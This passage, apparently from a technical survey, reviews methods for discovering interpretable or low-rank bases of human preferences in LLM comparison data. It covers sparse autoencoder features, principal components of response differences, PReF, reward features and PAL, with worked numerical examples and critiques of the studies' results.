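A name can pass this test and still describe its feature only roughly. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation was 0.33, so the typical name accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in its feature. Even a perfect name could not reach 1, because the answers have three values and the features vary continuously. It is still sensible to look at examples before relying on a name, as the researchers advise.

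Sparsity makes naming easier. An average of 19.6 of the 32 sparse features passed the test, compared with 4.9 when Movva and colleagues used principal component analysis, the method behind eigenfaces. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith repeated the comparison on a mixture of three datasets in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), and 18 sparse features passed, compared with four from principal component analysis.

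The features may also be more stable than the constitutions, which changed almost completely when a different model wrote them. On HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues reran the method with a different embedding model, and separately with different random starting values, and found close counterparts for most features. But the evidence is a handful of examples, and the procedure always pairs a feature with its nearest neighbour, even when the two are not similar. One of the printed pairs matches a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action with one about responding briefly and without detail.

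### Which features predict the vote?

Only now do the votes enter. For each feature j, the researchers fitted the regression

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here z_j is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If β_j is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that A wins by exp(0.5) = 1.65, which takes an even contest to 62 per cent.

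The term γℓ holds length constant. Without it, the estimated effect of a feature such as "gives detailed explanations" would include whatever advantage long answers have. The regression does not hold the other features constant, so the estimates for overlapping features can reflect the same preference. On Community Alignment, writing prose instead of a list lowers a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, and writing prose without an outline or letter template lowers it by 35. These two estimates probably measure much the same preference, so they should not be added together.

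Movva and colleagues tested how well all the features together predict the votes. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the predicted chance of an A win is higher for a randomly chosen pair that A won than for a randomly chosen pair that B won. For comparison, they also predicted the votes from all 1,536 numbers in d, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset. The study covers seven datasets, but the averages are for the five in the table.

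| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Fine-tuned reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

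On Arena, 32 features predict choices nearly as well as the reward model, but on HH-RLHF they do little better than guessing, while the reward model does much better. The results behind the 67 per cent average therefore vary widely.

Compressing the embedding from 1,536 numbers to 32 accounts for only about a third of the average gap between the features and the reward model. The full embedding difference reaches an average AUC of only 0.703, so most of what is missing either isn't in the embedding or can't be captured by a simple weighted sum. Part of it may depend on the prompt, which the method ignores. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combine the prompt with the response raised the full embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

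These results cover only conversations without an objectively correct answer. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and similar questions because they expected correctness to decide those votes and doubted that an embedding records whether an answer is correct. This is reasonable for a study of taste, but it excludes much of what people care about. GPT-4o gave accuracy as a reason for more than a quarter of the votes behind the 21 categories, but accuracy could hardly appear in these results. The AUC is also not evidence that the features' names describe them correctly, because the prediction uses only the features' values.

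### Checking against people's own reasons

In Community Alignment, annotators explained their choices in their own words for 44 per cent of the comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Movva and colleagues used these explanations, which the autoencoder never used, to check the feature names. For 5,000 comparisons, they asked a language model whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features, and it did in 60.4 per cent of cases. The figure was 33.3 per cent when they substituted four random features that were inactive for the pair.

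This is better evidence than the Prolific test of the 21 categories, in which raters explained strangers' votes by ticking boxes. The control matters because a third of explanations match four features that have nothing to do with the pair, presumably because the features are common themes. But the judge ignored whether the rater liked or disliked a feature. A complaint about bullet points would count as a match for a feature about bullet points, even if the regression showed that people like them. The test therefore supports the claim that the features describe differences people notice, but it doesn't check the signs of the weights, which come from the regression.

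People may also be wrong about why they chose a response. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured 12 properties of the responses in PRISM, such as length, lists and refusal phrases, and compared them with the reasons participants gave for their choices. The reasons had almost no association with the text properties meant to match them (0.03 on a standardised scale), but a much stronger one with participants' own impressions of the response (0.55). Someone who says they chose an answer because it was informative is probably reporting a real impression, but the answer's length may have contributed to it.

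Movva and colleagues also compared their features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten from each method on five datasets. After controlling for the others, 43 of the 50 features predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and they missed Arena users' preference for headings and lists. In a regression with both sets, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so the principles contained some information that the features lacked.

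### What a dataset can measure

Separating the autoencoder from the votes makes it possible to distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A *measurable preference* is a feature on which the paired responses in a dataset differ often enough for votes to show a preference. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts the votes. If both responses in every pair are polite, politeness is not measurable, and no number of votes will show whether people want it.

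Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but they saw different kinds of responses, and the resulting features differ too. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, some of which refused to discuss abortion or religion, and its features largely concern whether a response engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model that developers had asked to give varied answers, and its features concern content, such as sustainability, luxury, or practical steps as opposed to advice about mindset. A researcher who derived a preference basis from PRISM alone might wrongly conclude that people care mainly about tone and refusals, because the responses shown to annotators differed in those ways.

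The analysis of measurable preferences needs no human judgements, so a developer can run it before paying any raters. If the responses all take the same view of a subject, the developer can generate more varied ones instead of buying thousands of votes that can't show which view people prefer. This saves annotation whether or not people's preferences are low-dimensional.

Many measurable features do not predict people's choices. Seven of the 22 named features predict votes on Arena, and 13 of 23 predict choices on PRISM. On Community Alignment, 29 of 31 do, but it is the largest of the datasets, and with enough data even an effect of two or three percentage points becomes statistically significant.

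### When a preference changes sign

Only two preferences appear consistently across the datasets, one for direct, relevant answers and one for structured formatting. Most of the others are specific to one dataset. For example, PRISM has separate features for substantive information about abortion and about Israel and Palestine, which would be zero for nearly every prompt in the other datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the study, found that only five to ten concepts account for much of the signal that embeddings carry in each of six datasets, though the set of concepts differs between datasets.

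Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so features from different datasets cannot be compared directly. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 fairly general features and had a language model decide which response in a pair showed more of each feature, using 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. They then reran the regression, again holding length constant.

Several features had positive weights on some datasets and negative weights on others. A flippant joke improves a response's chances on Reddit and Arena but harms them on HH-RLHF. An informal tone clearly helps on Arena, but on PRISM it hurts more than any other feature tested. Reddit users like a critical stance that emphasises harms, but Community Alignment's annotators don't. The features from the separate autoencoders show a similar conflict over safety. Refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 points on Arena,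 whereas on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, fulfilling a request instead of refusing it lowers that chance by 34 points.

Developers often mix such datasets when they train a model. Opposite preferences about jokes can then cancel out, as the raters' preferences about length did in the brevity example.

A universal basis could still represent preferences whose signs reverse between datasets, provided that it allows negative weights. It is harder to tell whether a weight describes a person at all, since someone might enjoy a joke in a forum thread and resent one in an answer about abortion. The datasets differ in both people and prompts, so comparing them cannot show which causes the reversals.

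A feature's weight can be misleading out of context. On Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that people were rejecting advice they hadn't asked for. In one, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. A general dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75 per cent of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these votes may still learn to mark down environmental advice where it is wanted.

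Wedgwood and colleagues came closer to testing a shared basis. They trained one autoencoder on 27,734 pairs from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment together, then estimated the effect of each feature on the choices of people and of three language models. The same features could describe the choices of both people and models, with different weights. For example, all three models favoured responses that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility, while people tended to favour flexibility.

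However, the shared features predicted the three models' choices with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66. Neural networks trained directly on those choices, with access to the prompt, reached 0.81 to 0.84, so the shared features captured 35 to 47 per cent of the networks' gain over chance. The better predictors were much harder to interpret, with at most six nameable features out of 32. Wedgwood and colleagues did not report how well the shared features predict people's choices, which a test of a human preference basis would need.

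### Reversing a thousand votes

The strongest feature on Arena is refusal. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs with the highest values for this feature, one response typically declined a sexual, violent or otherwise harmful request and the other complied. Voters nearly always chose the response that complied. Three of the five features with the largest effects on Arena raise similar concerns.

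The researchers reversed the recorded vote on up to 1,000 of these pairs, so that the refusal counted as the winner, and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. In its safety questions, a reward model must give its highest score to the one response out of four that does not comply with the request. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

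With the original votes, the reward model was right 8.9 per cent of the time, much worse than chance, because it had learned to prefer compliance. Reversing 1,000 votes raised its accuracy to 46.2 per cent, while its performance on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. This small edit required no new human judgements.

The result is still far from safe by current standards, since the leading reward models that Malik and colleagues tested scored around 90 per cent or more on the same questions. The refusal is always the right answer in this test, so a model that had learned to favour refusals indiscriminately would also score well. The stable results on other skills make a severe problem of that kind less likely, but a direct test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

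Reversing the votes also changes what the data represent. The voters preferred the responses that complied, but the edited dataset records what the developer thinks they should have preferred. There is a good case for that when the request is harmful. The feature mainly helps by showing which votes the developer is overriding and how many there are.

The same edit changes how models rank. Reversing 1,000 votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's leaderboard position therefore depends partly on how often it complies with requests that other models refuse.

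### Paragraphs or lists

So far every weight has been an average over a whole dataset. To find out which features divide people, Movva and colleagues let the weight on each feature vary from one annotator to another in Community Alignment. For feature j and annotator a, they assume that

β_(j,a) ~ N(β_j, τ_j²),

which means that annotators' weights follow a bell curve with average β_j and standard deviation τ_j. A large τ_j indicates a feature on which people differ. The table gives the five features with the largest values. The last column is a calculation from the two before it, and shows the share of the bell curve that lies on the opposite side of zero from the average.

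| Feature | Average weight β | Spread τ | Implied minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

The choice between paragraphs and lists is by far the most divisive. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of annotators prefer paragraphs, unlike the majority (the rounded figures in the table give 19). They inferred this from the fitted curve rather than counting individuals, so it depends on the curve having roughly the right shape. The ranking of features by divisiveness seems fairly reliable, since repeating the analysis on two halves of the annotators gave rankings with a correlation of 0.77.

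About four in five people agree even on this feature, and the minority is smaller on the others in the table. This helps to explain why the shared direction does so well on Community Alignment. People differ mostly in how strongly they hold a preference, and strength matters less than sign for predicting which response they will pick.

Length could not appear in this ranking because the regression controls for it, which may be an important omission. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in the weights they gave several text properties, and the differences were largest, by a clear margin, for length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these weights also follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of participants would prefer the shorter response, other things being equal.

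To apply these findings, Movva and colleagues then fitted one set of weights for everybody, using only annotators who had made fewer than 100 judgements. For each of the more prolific annotators, they used one to 16 conversations to estimate a personal adjustment to the weight on paragraphs versus lists, and left every other weight at its shared value. The fitting procedure pulls the adjustment towards zero, so one or two odd choices cannot change it much. They tested the adjusted weights on the annotator's remaining conversations.

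The personal weight improved AUC by up to 1.1 per cent after 16 conversations, a small gain, as one would expect if roughly four-fifths of people already agree with the shared weight. The gain may be considerably larger for the minority who prefer paragraphs, but the researchers do not report it separately. They apparently chose the feature using data from the same prolific annotators, which could inflate the result a little, though the feature's lead is so large that they would probably have chosen it using another sample too.

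The researchers got more improvement from the first few conversations when they picked ones in which one response was clearly a list and the other clearly prose than when they picked at random. A developer can't learn whether someone prefers lists or prose from a pair in which both responses are lists. With named features, developers can choose informative pairs and so ask each new person for fewer judgements.

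The gain from this one weight is small enough to be compatible with the near-zero personalisation gain that Eldagla and colleagues found on the same dataset, especially as the annotators, methods and measures differ. One weight on a feature already known to divide people is also easier to estimate than several weights on directions that may not divide them.

The gain nearly vanishes with less data per person. The median annotator in Community Alignment held 26 conversations, while PRISM's participants held about six. Chen and colleagues split each PRISM participant's conversations into two random halves, estimated personal weights from each half, and found an average correlation of only 0.02 between the two sets of weights. No type of personal information they tried raised accuracy on held-out choices by more than 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the shared preferences, with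 no personal information, raised it by 1.11. PRISM's participants do differ, but six conversations per person are too few to determine how. In the simulations, real, stable differences of the estimated size produced correlations about this low with so few conversations.

Movva and colleagues also argue that personalising one feature at a time lets developers choose what to personalise. A developer may be happy to give some users paragraphs and others lists, but unwilling to adjust political content to each person's taste, since that could trap people in an echo chamber. The developer can do this by adjusting only the weight on a named formatting feature, whereas adjusting an unnamed direction might change the political content too.

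It is unclear whether the method could estimate a full set of weights for each person. Community Alignment has more data per person than any other dataset in the study, but Movva and colleagues still consider it too sparse to estimate many personal weights at once.

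## Principal directions and reward functions weighted for each person

Movva and colleagues gave up some predictive accuracy to get features that anyone can read. Other researchers put prediction first. They look for directions or functions that predict choices well when each person weights them differently, and leave naming them until later. Decomposed Reward Models derive their directions from the differences between responses. PReF, reward features and PAL learn from the ways raters disagree, which is closer to the purpose of a preference basis.

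### Principal components of response differences

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, record each comparison as a difference between embeddings,

z = e(chosen) − e(rejected),

and apply principal component analysis, the method behind eigenfaces, to a large collection of these differences. The resulting directions are at right angles to one another and come in order of variance. Each one serves as a reward function, which gives a response a higher score the further its embedding lies in that direction. Luo and colleagues call the resulting functions Decomposed Reward Models.

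Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, brevity and accuracy, and there are four comparisons. The second and third columns of the table show how far the winner led on each quality.

| Comparison | Lead in brevity | Lead in accuracy | Brevity + accuracy | Accuracy − brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The average lead is 0 in brevity and 3 in accuracy. Subtracting this average from each lead leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each quality then has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. The direction of greatest variance is "brief and accurate", with a variance of 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. The perpendicular direction, "brief but inaccurate", has a variance of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.

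The first component therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. As a reward function, it gives the winner the higher score in three of the four comparisons. The second component accounts for only 20 per cent of the variance. It gets all four comparisons wrong, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the reversed version in the last column ("accurate but long") gets all four right, which makes it the best predictor here.

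The calculation doesn't use the raters' identities, so the components would be the same whether the four comparisons came from four people or from one person on four occasions. Each data point is a pair of responses, and a large variance means only that the pairs differ a lot in that direction. In eigenfaces, by contrast, each data point is a photograph of a person, so the variance is among people.

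Even the votes have little effect on the components. Reversing a vote turns z into −z, which leaves every square and every product of two coordinates unchanged, so the votes affect the components only through the average that the analysis subtracts. The components mostly describe how responses differ, much like Movva and colleagues' measurable preferences.

Luo and colleagues justify their choice of method with an argument that the best-fitting preference direction is approximately a principal component. They describe the link as approximate, but the problem is more serious than that. They assume that the average difference is zero and that scores are small, and add a penalty of λ times the squared length of the direction w. For small scores, 1 − σ(s) is about 1/2 − s/4, so the condition for the best w becomes

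Σw = −8λw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. A covariance matrix cannot stretch a vector by a negative amount, so the only solution is w = 0. This makes sense, because the average difference between winners and losers is what holds the shared preference. Once it is gone, there is no overall direction left to find. The components may still be useful, but the usefulness has to come from the experiments.

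### A hundred components and five examples

The embeddings in the main experiments have 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, and the analysis yields as many components. The full set rotates the original space without compressing it. Luo and colleagues used the 100 components with the largest variance because adding more brought no further improvement. They derived the components from 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models.

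Some individual components are very accurate. On comparisons about humour, the best component for the smaller model was right 96.4 per cent of the time, against 69.0 per cent for a standard single-score reward model. Luo and colleagues chose the best component using the test results, which inflates its score, but if 100 components guessed at random on 80 comparisons, the best would be right only about 64 per cent of the time. The same component was joint best on user-friendliness, and another was best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity, so the components don't match named qualities one to one.

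To adapt to a new "user", Luo and colleagues measure how badly each component predicts a few example comparisons. If L_i is the average Bradley–Terry loss of component i, its weight is

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j).

A component that fits the examples perfectly has a loss of 0, and one that scores every pair equally has a loss of log 2, so the first gets only twice the weight of the second. The formula works mainly by giving little weight to components that rank the pairs in the wrong order.

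Each "user" in these experiments is a category in a benchmark. In RPR, which tests preferences that depend on context, one user is the set of comparisons about humour and another is the set about scientific rigour. The table compares the 100 principal components with 100 random directions, which Luo and colleagues weighted in the same way. Where they tried two kinds of random direction, the table shows the better of the two results.

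| Model that supplied the embeddings | Test and number of examples | Single score | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR, 5 | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RPR, 5 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench, 15 | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RewardBench, 15 | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
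| Gemma-2-9B chat model | RPR, 5 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The principal components win every time. With the smallest model, though, random directions already deliver around 70 per cent of the improvement over a single score, so most of that gain comes from reweighting a varied set of directions and not from choosing the principal ones. With the other two models the principal components matter much more. (For the chat model, the paper's text reports a gain of 26 per cent over the single score on RPR. Its own table shows a gain of five percentage points. The 26 per cent is the gain over random directions.)

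The results show that a few examples can steer a reward model towards a known criterion. Testing whether the components also capture how people differ requires data that record which rater made each judgement.

### Factorising a table of people and comparisons

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (PReF), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arrange people's choices between responses in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared *base functions*, with weights that can be positive or negative.

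To see why this assumption helps, suppose there are two base functions, brevity and warmth. In pair 1 the left-hand response is 1 unit briefer, in pair 2 it is 1 unit warmer, and in pair 3 it is both. The entries show how many points higher the left-hand response scores for each person.

| Person (weights on brevity, warmth) | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
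| C (0, −2) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In every row, the third entry is the sum of the other two, so we can work out a person's preference on the third pair from the first two without asking. The table has rank two, and adding a thousand more people and pairs would not change that as long as only brevity and warmth mattered.

In practice, most of the table is empty, and the developer sees only which response each person chose, not the weights or the scores. Shenfeld and colleagues recover them in three steps.

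The first step is a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that writes a table as a sum of layers, ordered from largest to smallest. Each entry in a layer is the product of one number for the person and one number for the pair. Keeping the J largest layers gives each person J provisional weights and each pair J provisional feature values.

Next, they train a small language model to predict those feature values from the text. Without this step, the method would have no feature values for responses outside the table.

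Finally, they adjust the language model and the personal weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty on large weights. Because the weights and the reward functions multiply each other, this joint fitting can settle on a poor solution. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead of the decomposition, the results varied much more between training runs.

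PReF requires several people to judge the same pair of responses. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their judgements don't overlap, and few other public datasets meet the requirement. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore relied heavily on simulated users.

### Choosing the next question

For a new person, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution and is easy to compute. The remaining problem is choosing which pairs to show the person.

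Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair whose outcome is hardest to pin down given the remaining uncertainty about the weights. If f is the difference between two responses on the base functions and p is the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first, each answered question adds p(1 − p) f fᵀ to a matrix H, which begins as a small multiple β of the identity matrix. H keeps count of how much information there is about each direction. The next question is the pair with the largest value of

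fᵀ H⁻¹ f.

Suppose that β is 1 and that someone has answered eight questions in which the responses differed by 1 unit of brevity and each was predicted to be equally likely to be chosen. Each question adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the brevity entry in H, which rises from 1 to 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3, while the warmth entry stays at 1. Another pair that differs by 1 unit of brevity now has a value of 1/3, and a pair that differs by 1 unit of warmth has a value of 1, so the program asks about warmth. A question with a more predictable answer adds less to H, only about 0.05 at p = 0.95.

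The developer can generate a suitable pair of responses instead of waiting for one. Shenfeld and colleagues identify the direction about which H contains the least information, then have a language model write two responses at opposite ends of it. In their simulations, 15 questions chosen for uncertainty gave the program as much information as more than 40 chosen at random.

Movva and colleagues also chose informative pairs, but they had to know beforehand that the format was worth asking about, whereas PReF goes through all its reward functions automatically.

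### Simulated users and real volunteers

PReF reports results from three tests. The win rates in the table show how often personalised responses beat unpersonalised ones. A language model judged the first two tests, and the volunteers themselves judged the third.

| Test | Who made the choices | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | GPT-4o playing 84 users | 77% after 5 answers, 83% after 10, 85% after 20 |
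| PRISM profiles | GPT-4o playing some 1,500 PRISM participants | 76.7% after 5 answers, 80.2% after 10 |
| Volunteers | 28 people | 67% after 15 answers |

Each of the 84 users in the Attributes data has two traits from a list of seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise, formal or informal, and polite or rude. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated each user by instructing GPT-4o to prefer responses with that user's traits, such as concise and humorous ones, and then having it make 100 choices. A low-rank basis describes these users well because the researchers built them from this small set of traits.

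The PRISM test is only partly more realistic, because GPT-4o read a real participant's profile, including their age, values and stated preferences, and guessed what they would choose. Performance improved little beyond six base functions, and the size of the layers in the table also dropped off at about that point. Six may be a good estimate of the number of ways GPT-4o's portrayals differ, but real participants could differ in more ways than their profiles show, or in fewer ways than the portrayals do.

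The most quoted figure, "up to x30 fewer answers", appears in the paper's opening diagram as a reduction relative to standard RLHF. The text gives a factor of 25 and compares PReF with a separate reward model trained for each person on only that person's answers. The separate model needed more than 500 comparisons, so either factor means around 20 answers with PReF. Nobody would seriously train a model for each user this way. A standard pooled reward model needs no answers from a new user, and PReF's simulated gain over it was 10 to 15 per cent in AUC with fewer than ten answers.

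The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each made 30 choices. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to learn the person's weights, using base functions from the Attributes simulation. In the last 15, one response was GPT-4o's answer to a request for a short paragraph, and the other was a revision of it chosen to suit the person's estimated weights. The volunteers didn't know that the task had two halves. They preferred the revision 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6. (The main text counts 28 volunteers, but the breakdown of results covers 25.)

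This is encouraging, since real people answered only 15 questions and functions learned from simulated users still proved useful. However, the study had no control for revision itself, so everyone may have liked the revised answers better because they were more engaging or more confident than a plain paragraph. To isolate the gain from personalisation, Shenfeld and colleagues would have had to compare each volunteer's revision with one chosen for the average volunteer or for a different volunteer. Some people chose the personalised response nearly every time, while others were almost indifferent. The researchers suggest that the seven attributes may not include anything the indifferent group cares about.

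### Many bases, the same predictions

Like other unnamed directions, PReF's base functions allow remixing that leaves every prediction unchanged, so they need not be the "real" components of anyone's taste. To see why, write a person's weights as a column w and the base functions' values for a response as a column f, so that the score is wᵀf. Now take any invertible matrix R, which means any mixing of the functions that can be undone. Replace the functions by f′ = Rf and the weights by w′ = (R⁻¹)ᵀw. The new score is

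w′ᵀf′ = wᵀR⁻¹Rf = wᵀf.

No quantity of comparisons can therefore favour one version over the other.

A person's weights can be misleading when read one at a time, because different functions and weights can represent the same preferences. For example, a person might have a weight of 2 on brevity and 1 on warmth. If one response is 1 unit briefer and 1 unit colder than another, it scores higher for this person by 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 point. The two functions can be replaced by their sum, "brief and warm", and their difference, "brief but cold". The person's weights are then 1.5 and 0.5, the response leads by 0 and 2 on the new functions, and its total lead is still 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. But the person now has a positive weight on a function that rewards coldness, even though they like warmth.

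With K functions, R contains K² numbers that the data do not determine, or 36 for a basis of six. Eldagla and colleagues point out that one can therefore choose R to make an individual basis function look as similar as one likes to a named concept, without changing any prediction. PReF's penalty on large weights does not solve this, because rotating everyone's weights together leaves their lengths, and so the penalty, unchanged.

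The title of Vodrahalli and colleagues' paper on 21 categories uses the word "canonical". A factorised basis could be called canonical only if an extra condition singled it out, and there are several candidates for that condition.

One way to fix the directions is to require that they be perpendicular and ordered by variance, as in principal component analysis. They are then unique except for their signs, as long as no two variances are equal. The result depends on which variance is used. Luo and colleagues' components are unique for a given collection of response pairs, but a collection with more jokes or more code would produce different ones. Eldagla and colleagues propose using the variance among people instead. They subtract the average from each person's scoring direction, find the principal axes of what remains, and rotate these axes with varimax, which favours loadings that are either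 large or close to zero. The resulting axes depend on the sample of people but not on the arbitrary starting basis. They are worth interpreting only if the differences between people's fitted weights are real.

Sparsity is a second candidate. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that its features are determined up to an invertible matrix. It adds the condition that the fitted weights have no more non-zero entries, on average, than the true ones. This could work for the Attributes users, who each have two non-zero weights out of seven in the original basis. Almost any remixing would give them seven, so the original axes give the simplest description. If real people care a little about everything, no basis makes their weights sparse, and the condition does not help.

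A developer can also define the functions by hand, for instance by measuring brevity as a word count. This makes their meaning clear from the start, but the developer gives up the search for functions nobody has thought of.

These conditions can all produce a unique answer on one dataset. A harder test, as with the Big Five, is whether similar functions reappear with new people and new questions. Shenfeld and colleagues recovered some of the traits they had put into the Attributes data. GPT-4 described two of the principal axes as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". This is a useful check on the method, but the researchers already knew the traits were there.

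### More raters or more answers from each?

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposed nearly the same model as PReF at about the same time. It also represents each person by weights on shared functions, called reward features. Its main contribution is an analysis of how the number of raters and the number of comparisons per rater affect learning.

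Suppose that m raters each judge n pairs. Barreto and colleagues compare a predictor's average loss on these data with its average loss over the whole population, where losses run from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], with g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and V_between is how much people's average losses differ. Only V_within is divided by n, so more comparisons from the same raters help average out each rater's noise but can't make up for having sampled too few people.

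To see the size of the effect, take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

Collecting more comparisons from the same 100 people barely lowers the bound, however many are added. Spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 people lowers it by almost three quarters. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different rater.

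That last bound measures how well a sample represents a population when the predictor is already specified, so it doesn't show how to learn a preference basis. With only one comparison from each rater, developers cannot learn any rater's weights, and therefore cannot learn which features separate people. Barreto and colleagues connect the theory to their model by treating the estimation of weights as part of the predictor, which then needs additional comparisons from each person. The sensible number per rater is therefore more than one, though the analysis does not determine how many. It does support recruiting many raters once each person has given enough answers to estimate their weights.

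Personal weights can make a predictor less efficient. If everybody agrees, distinguishing between people doesn't improve its predictions, and it may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

No individual human rater made a choice in the experiments. For most experiments, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 computable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and simulated users who like or dislike each one, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. The model learned its own features from these users' choices. With ten examples from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70 per cent of their preferences. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. The model performed well on strongly divided users only when it learned 32 or more features, although only 13 had generated the data.

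In one comparison from these experiments, relevant to Decomposed Reward Models, Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices and fitted a new final layer for each user. Accuracy did not improve over the pooled model, apparently because features learned without regard to who was choosing had lost the information about how users differ. Adverb counts are an extreme case, since a model of overall quality is unlikely to encode them, but the result suggests that rater identities should be included before the features are learned, not just afterwards.

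In a further test, eight or ten existing reward models served as the users. Barreto and colleagues first removed the examples on which two or fewer of these models disagreed with the rest, then held out each model in turn and estimated its weights from 50 examples. Reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. Each "user" here is an average over many people, so the researchers expect, but have not shown, a larger advantage with individuals.

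### Ideal points instead of directions

A weighted sum of base functions implies, oddly, that someone who likes brevity will always prefer a shorter answer. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each person an *ideal point*, an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. The closer a response is to that point, the more the person likes it. *PAL* places each person's ideal point among K shared prototypes, using non-negative weights that add up to one.

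Suppose length is all that matters, and the two prototypes are at 100 and 500 words. A person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 500 = 200 words. They prefer a response of 150 words to one of 20 or 400, because 150 is closer to 200.

PAL is closer to PReF than it looks. With x as the length of a response and a as the ideal, both in hundreds of words, the score is

−(x − a)² = −x² + 2ax − a².

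The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in a comparison. The first term depends on the response but not on the person. Only 2ax is personal, and since a is a weighted sum of the prototypes, 2ax is a weighted sum of K shared functions. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse mathematically, PAL is therefore a preference basis with a common term added. (In a second version, the ideal depends on the prompt as well.)

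Because of the restriction on the weights, nobody in the example can have an ideal of 50 words, which lies outside the range of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to people whose ideals fall outside that range. The restriction also does not make the prototypes unique. Prototypes at 0 and 600 words could represent the same person, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

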